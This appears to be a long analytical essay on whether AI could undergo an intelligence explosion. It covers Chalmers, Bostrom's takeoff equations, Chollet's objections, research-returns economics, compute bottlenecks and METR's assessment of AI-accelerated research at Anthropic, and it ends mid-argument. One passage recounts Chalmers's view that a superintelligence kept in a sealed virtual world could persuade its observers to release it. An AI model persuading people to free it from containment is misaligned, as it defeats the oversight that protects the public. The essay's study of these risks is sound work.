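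Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people can have large effects. He observes that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But a single example doesn't measure how large such effects usually are, and Turing was not the only person close to the idea. The American logician Alonzo Church answered the mathematical question behind Turing's design in the same year. Chalmers had named this thesis as the most promising place to attack his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries it answers had concentrated on the thesis.

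### What could stop it, and what would happen to people

Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would prevent the loop from working: intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows does so without improving others. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, such as war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of interest in going further, or a deliberate ban.

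The correlation problem looks more serious now than it did in 2010. Chalmers's argument works with any ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, so intelligence need not be one measurable thing. But other abilities must rise along with that one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether all minds fit on a single scale, and warns that excellent performance on one kind of test does not imply broad ability. Tests by METR and Epoch AI support this warning, since AI has improved much faster at work that a program can check than at work that takes judgment. Runaway improvement in programming alone would still be dramatic, but it might not produce a good military commander or a wise adviser.

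Chalmers thought that if anything stopped machines from pulling ahead, it would most likely be a decision by people or the machines themselves not to continue. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the American government would not ban the research, since a foreign power would then get there first. He suggested giving the first AIs a strong dislike of creating successors, so that people could examine each generation before allowing the next. He also considered keeping them in a sealed virtual world, but concluded that a superintelligence could get out of any such world. People would have to observe it to learn anything from it, and it could use whatever they observed to persuade them to let it out.

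If superintelligence does arrive, Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people:

- Extinction: the human race ends.
- Isolation: people live apart from the machines, with little or no contact.
- Inferiority: people share a world with machines that are far more capable.
- Integration: people become superintelligent too, by enhancing their brains or by uploading.

He prefers integration, and thinks keeping up with machines would eventually mean giving up the biological brain altogether. He rejects inferiority mainly because machines would work much faster than people and because it would make human lives less significant. He dismisses it too quickly, since "inferiority" covers everything from captivity to a comfortable retirement. Most people already live among others who are far better than they are at nearly everything they do, and few consider their own lives pointless. The outcomes can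 also coexist, with some people choosing integration and others isolation.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about speed to a much wider audience. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, O grows with I. The simplest assumption is that O = cI, where c is a constant. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through two cases.

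If recalcitrance is constant, so that R = k, then

dI/dt = (c/k)I, which gives I = I₀e^(ct/k)

This is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, then

dI/dt = (c/k)I², which gives I = I₀/(1 − cI₀t/k)

This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity when t = k/(cI₀). Suppose that I starts at 1 and k/c is 18 months, so both systems begin by improving at the same rate. After nine months, the first has reached 1.65 and the second has reached 2. After 17 months, they have reached 2.6 and 18, and at 18 months the second becomes infinite.

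The difference is in how much work each doubling takes. With constant recalcitrance, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI is also twice as capable, so it finishes in the same time. With falling recalcitrance, the work per doubling stays the same, so an AI that is twice as capable finishes in half the time. In one of Bostrom's examples, which he says assumes constant recalcitrance, the AI's capability reaches infinity at 18 months. He probably means constant work per doubling, which is the falling-recalcitrance case above.

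The formula cannot show which case is true. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which Yudkowsky's institute published in defense of Bostrom, stresses that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only". People have since tried to measure the returns, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating.

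Bostrom defined three speeds of takeoff. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, partly because a new human-level AI might make easy gains, such as by running on spare computers and reading the Internet at enormous speed.

Readers discussing *Superintelligence 6* were unconvinced. One asked why a human-level AI that could read super-fast would not have already read most of the Internet on its way to that level. This was a good objection, because developers trained language models on much of the public Internet years before the models could do a professional's work, and spent billions of dollars on computers along the way. They have therefore already made much of that easy gain.

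Bostrom's speeds are hard to apply to real AI because machines pass the human level at different times in different subjects. In mathematics, AI matched the best high-school students in July 2025, and djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later. That would make the pace in mathematics moderate by Bostrom's definition. But people designed the training and bought the computers, so this does not show that a machine can improve itself at that speed.

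### Chollet's objection

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the programming toolkit Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone cannot raise it very far. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for a week. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved little by modern standards, and people with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world. Chollet credited civilization rather than individuals with solving hard problems, and he thought its progress had been roughly linear because each improvement creates a new bottleneck. He repeats the bottleneck argument in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*.

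Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply is that most of those problems belong to worlds without any patterns, and people do not live in such a world. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule of Laplace's gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

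(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a program that always answers 73 percent, which is right only for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails alternated. Some methods can be far more general than others even if none is perfectly general.

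Yudkowsky answers the claim about gifted people by arguing that human brains are all nearly the same, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go from the rules alone and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game in thousands of years.

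Yudkowsky wins the argument over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but bottlenecks can still make a takeoff slow, and he partly concedes this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, without faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up only 50 times. Go also suits his case unusually well, because a program can play millions of games against itself and know at once who won. Mathematics turned out to be similar, but researchers in medicine and engineering have to wait for real-world results. He fairly calls Chollet's linear progress "falsified" by the roughly exponential growth of the world economy, but growth of a few percent a year is much slower than an explosion.

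In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with technology and other aids. People in this dispute tend to mix the two. Human intelligence has changed little while techne has grown enormously, which supports Chollet's view of where human power comes from. But an AI could use civilization's existing tools and knowledge from its first day, and copy whatever it learned to other machines.

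### What researchers thought in 2017

Grace's team put the explosion argument to machine-learning researchers in their 2016 survey, which they published in 2017. In the version they described, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The researchers rated the chance that this was broadly correct:

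| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29 percent, whom the philosopher David Thorstad calls a "nontrivial minority", thought it was probably right. They answered before large language models existed. Knowing how to train neural networks also gave them no special expertise on whether research gets harder as it advances, which is partly a question for economists.

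## Diminishing returns and the mathematics of runaway growth

The best-known argument that research gets harder as it advances came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review* in October 2011, in response to Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists their premises: human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equally capable mind from scratch. They thought none of these would happen by 2045.

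Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called the obstacle to understanding the brain the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, so each step takes longer than the last. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Allen and Greaves's example of a bird. A programmer with a complete diagram of its anatomy still couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

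Kurzweil replied within days, in a piece that a blog reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, and argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many large computer programs. This argument is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go, for example, fit on one page, but people studied the game for thousands of years without mastering it.

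Allen was right that neuroscience would advance slowly, but AI developers made progress without it. A more general version of his complexity brake still applies to AI research if each advance in a field takes more work than the last, an effect economists have measured.

### How much harder research gets

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the progress of several industries with the research that went into them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, halved about every 13 years. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites that figure against the prediction that AI will transform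 technology quickly.

But the chip data are much less discouraging than they look. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips themselves had done the research, so that twice as many transistors meant twice as many researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. This case is unrealistic because better chips also needed increasingly expensive factories, but it shows that research can get much harder without ruling out a runaway.

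For the whole economy, by contrast, the same economists estimate that each doubling of productivity took about three doublings of research effort. If research capacity had grown only as fast as productivity, progress would have slowed.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also distinguishes the pace of progress from the effort each improvement takes. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work at once and saved them from repeating each other's work, so progress could speed up even while each improvement took more effort.

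### Thorstad's objections

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), Thorstad argues in detail against the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes many times more intelligent than people. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which rarely happens, so he thinks the claim needs unusually strong evidence. He finds that Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide it.

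He cites Bloom and colleagues' results as evidence that good ideas get harder to find. He adds that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that chipmakers face physical limits as transistors approach the size of atoms. His last objection is that growth in hardware does not bring equal growth in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved roughly in a straight line.

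That last objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. The usual chess rating system adds about 400 points each time a player's odds of winning become ten times better, so steady growth in rating points is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is the true measure of chess ability, and nobody has one for general intelligence either, so "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning.

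Supporters can avoid this problem by counting work instead of measuring intelligence. If better software lets a company run the same AI researcher on a tenth of the computing power, it can run ten on the computers that used to run one. Counting work also gives supporters their best answer to the evidence that ideas get harder to find. The researchers in the chip data were people, and their number grew by about 7 percent a year, while the number of AI researchers could grow as fast as the software improves. Whether that is fast enough depends on a number that people can at least try to estimate. This answer does not address bottlenecks or physical limits, which are Thorstad's stronger objections.

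### The condition for a runaway

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of computers can do. Let R be research input. A standard model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research by people, gives the growth rate of A as

(1/A) · dA/dt = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. To keep A growing at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β. Each doubling of R then supports λ/β doublings of A, and this ratio is the return to research, r.

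Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Choosing units in which R = A gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving its own software, but more and more slowly.

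The time that A takes to double is

T = ∫ da / a^(1+λ−β), from a = A to a = 2A

The doubling time is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87, so the doublings get shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first. With λ = 0.8, the factor is about 1.15, and the total time grows without limit. The table gives the number of years each case takes if the first doubling takes one year.

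| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | about a million times | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times.

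Even with r below 1, progress could speed up so much for a time that people could easily mistake it for runaway growth. Suppose that on the day AI takes over research, it provides ten times the effort people had been providing. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times faster. It then slows, but it doesn't return to its pace before the takeover until efficiency has risen 10,000-fold.

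The technology writer Ramez Naam used a version of this reasoning in 2014 to argue that machine intelligence would not undergo runaway growth. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. This calculation is inconsistent, because by the same rule the team, with an intelligence of 1, could never have built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If the team did build it, a designer twice as able should reach 2.8 in the same time. Naam's conclusion still holds, because his assumption amounts to an r of one half, which means that intelligence rises only in a straight line even if each AI builds on the last one's work.

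A developer could also slow a runaway on purpose. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates what would happen if a developer moved a growing share of its AI researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. With r at about 1.4, growth would be only exponential if the developer had moved 47 percent of them by the time AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85 percent by the time it was a thousand times as capable. The developer would have to give up more of its lead at each step, and its rivals might not do the same.

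### Fixed computers and unlimited researchers

So far the model has left out experiments, which Max More thought even a very fast mind would have to wait for. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and they do not automatically get more of it by having better ideas.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its compute per researcher. A high σ means that clever researchers can make up for missing computers, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. A σ near zero means that the two go together in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. With equal weight on research compute K and researchers L, a standard formula for research effort is

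F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is one half, this simplifies to 1/(½/K + ½/L). As L grows without limit, ½/L approaches zero and F approaches 2K. An infinite number of researchers then achieves only twice as much as the original number. The table shows research effort for several values of σ when compute stays at 1.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
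| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the condition for runaway growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2, because researchers supply only half of the effect. If σ is below 1, runaway growth cannot last unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because progress would then have run away even with a fixed number of human researchers.

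Even when σ is below 1, the cap on research effort can be high, although people on both sides sometimes treat such a value as settling the question. At a σ of 0.9, the cap is 512 times the original effort, which would allow an enormous burst before growth slowed. The cap also rises when companies buy more computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that put growth in the world's AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. If computing were a complete bottleneck, so that research effort could rise only that fast, and r were 1, efficiency would still grow 3.3-fold a year, close to its recent pace.

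Human labor can be a bottleneck too. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some research tasks still require people. Better software adds more AI workers, but it also has to make AI able to take over those tasks. The slower of these two changes determines how fast research capacity grows in the long run. An AI system that needs a person to choose its research questions might face this bottleneck even with unlimited computers.

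Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt" that ends because AI improves only part of the process. As with the clerical share of Licklider's work, the rest limits the total gain. If the part AI doesn't improve makes up half the cost of training a model, efficiency can at most double. Some steps also have limited room to improve. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

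A company might escape these limits by using its profits to buy more computers and data. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) rates it "very unlikely" that unexpectedly hard research would prevent explosive economic growth, partly because computers might do people's work so cheaply. This argument is about an economy that keeps building computers, so it doesn't show whether improvements in software alone could cause runaway growth.

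### Estimates of the return to research

In a 2025 article for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that r is probably somewhat above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They guessed that a runaway in software had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

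In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined the returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put much of the probability above 1, but their ranges also extended well below it. They considered the underlying data very imperfect.

Cunningham and colleagues made a different calculation, which includes how much better AI makes research as well as how many AI researchers there are. They multiply three numbers:

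- the return to research, r
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They estimated that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research input also tripled, which makes the first number, r, equal to 1. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the score. For the acceleration to continue, those seven points have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

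Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point since early 2025. They concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain per point was probably rising.

The threshold depends heavily on the first number. The same paper lists several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and each leads to a different result. The middle column assumes that research input triples each year.

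| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9 percent gain would already be enough for a runaway. That does not mean one has started, because the 9 percent probably comes from exaggerated reports, and research input may now be growing much faster than threefold. The estimates also differ in scope, as the two lowest cover only the first and longest stage of training. Still, choosing a different published figure can reverse the conclusion.

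In a July summary for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration very loose and say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress. They list many possible bottlenecks but find overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

One small experiment suggests that today's AI agents reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. METR studied a contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1 percent improvement in speed takes human contributors about $2,500 worth of work. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run by one agent on one problem, and a better agent might have gone further.

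### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, σ is high.

The companies did that, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computers. But the largest models were growing quickly, so researchers may have used more computers because a full-scale experiment needed more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, the value at which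 extra researchers would add nothing without more computers.

Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had figures for the compute used in training but not for experiments, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean that research used nine times as much as training. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the estimates, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be badly wrong.

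Even the high estimate is not very stable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold that separates a capped process from an uncapped one. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference is large for this question.

The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments can replace big ones. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, raw compute is the right measure. Researchers do extrapolate from small models to large ones, though not always successfully. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The value of some of the best ideas may therefore be visible only at a size that is expensive to test. But companies that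 expected to build bigger models had good reason to look for ideas that suit large models. With computing power fixed, AI researchers might look for a different kind of improvement, as university laboratories with small budgets already do.

### An experiment that would help

These questions are hard to answer from historical data because the inputs all grew at once. From 2014 to 2024 the companies hired more people, bought more computers, trained bigger models and found better algorithms, all at fairly steady rates. A statistician can measure how fast the total grew, but can't reliably tell how much of that growth each input caused. The data also come almost entirely from a time when people did the research, so they can't show what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same.

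To separate the effects of labor and compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would add AI labor instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

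But doubling is probably too small a change. With equal weights in the formula above, a team with twice as many researchers and the same compute would produce 33 percent more if σ is 0.5 and 46 percent more if σ is 2, a difference that luck could easily hide. A tenfold change would make the difference much clearer, and a company could make one by cutting compute instead of adding people. A team that lost 90 percent of its compute would keep 18 percent of its output if σ is 0.5 and 43 percent if σ is 2. The test would have to run for months, because a team used to plentiful compute needs time to learn to work with less.

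Such a test would measure only the second condition. Estimating r would also require tracking how quickly improvements get harder over many rounds of research, using a good measure of software efficiency. AI companies could help a great deal by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for spending on AI agents.

### Where physical limits come in

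When r is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has to fail before that date, as the population formula did. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, accepted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Even Kurzweil found such a singularity hard to believe. In a 2003 discussion, he preferred a formula that grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date, because "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

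Software efficiency must have a ceiling, since any task takes some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how high it is. In the example with an r of 1.2, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 5.8 years and a millionfold in 7.2. If the ceiling were a millionfold rather than a thousandfold, the runaway growth would last less than a year and a half longer, but the machines would be far more capable at the end.

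A second limit is the time each round of improvement takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, though growth could still be faster than any exponential. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, adding the same small amount every time is enough to reach infinity.

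Training and testing a model will always take some time, so Ord considers it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If a round can never take less than a month, the example with an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year reaches that limit after about seven years, when efficiency has risen roughly 250,000-fold. Each later round would have to more than double efficiency to keep up with the formula.

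## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The formula for runaway growth assumes that AI does all the research. In 2026 it did a growing part, and people disagreed about the effect partly because they were measuring different things:

- how much of the code AI writes
- how much more researchers get done with AI than without it
- how fast new models improve, compared with earlier ones

Faster improvement in models would show that AI progress is speeding up, but the share of code AI writes and the productivity of researchers don't show this on their own. If engineers spend as long checking AI's code as they used to spend writing their own, AI can write nearly all the code without saving any time. And if researchers become twice as productive but the remaining problems become twice as hard, models improve at the same pace as before.

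### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives unusually detailed internal figures. Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. By then, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

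Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Now that code takes less effort to write, engineers also do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Claude did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would never have paid someone to spend that long on them.

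Code can also pass automated tests without being good enough to keep. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard programming test. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that eight times as much code probably makes a researcher more than twice as productive. The gain depends on how important code is to the research. In a simple model where code has a weight of α in a researcher's output, eight times as much code multiplies the output by 8^α. That doubles it if α is one third, but raises it by only 23 percent if α is one tenth. Kwa also guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast,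 because research also depends on computing power.

### Developers who felt faster

In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took about 20 percent longer when AI was allowed.

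The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown found in the trial is out of date. The trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, since the programmers had just done the work and were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or did not submit tasks they were unwilling to do without it. On the remaining tasks, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Both differences could be due to chance, and the missing tasks probably made the gain look smaller than it was.

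Anthropic's own survey shows a much larger effect. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that, for the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. He considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic survey was too small and too coarse to be much use.

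Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains Anthropic's main models, so there is much less left to gain there.

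Claude has also done a research project, with little help, on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the people, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

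A model's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had done badly.

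### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table takes their results from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

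| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Pace with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | about 80% |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

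The 80 percent figure is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

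Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

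The estimate also relies on models that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

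The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's might come from the same improvement in training, made later. This objection is serious because the two changes look alike on the public charts, and the evidence that might distinguish them is redacted.

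Anthropic's own view changed over these months. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

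### How much credit belongs to computing power

The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but thinks that AI deserves less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, which pays for experiments. He uses a model in which

progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

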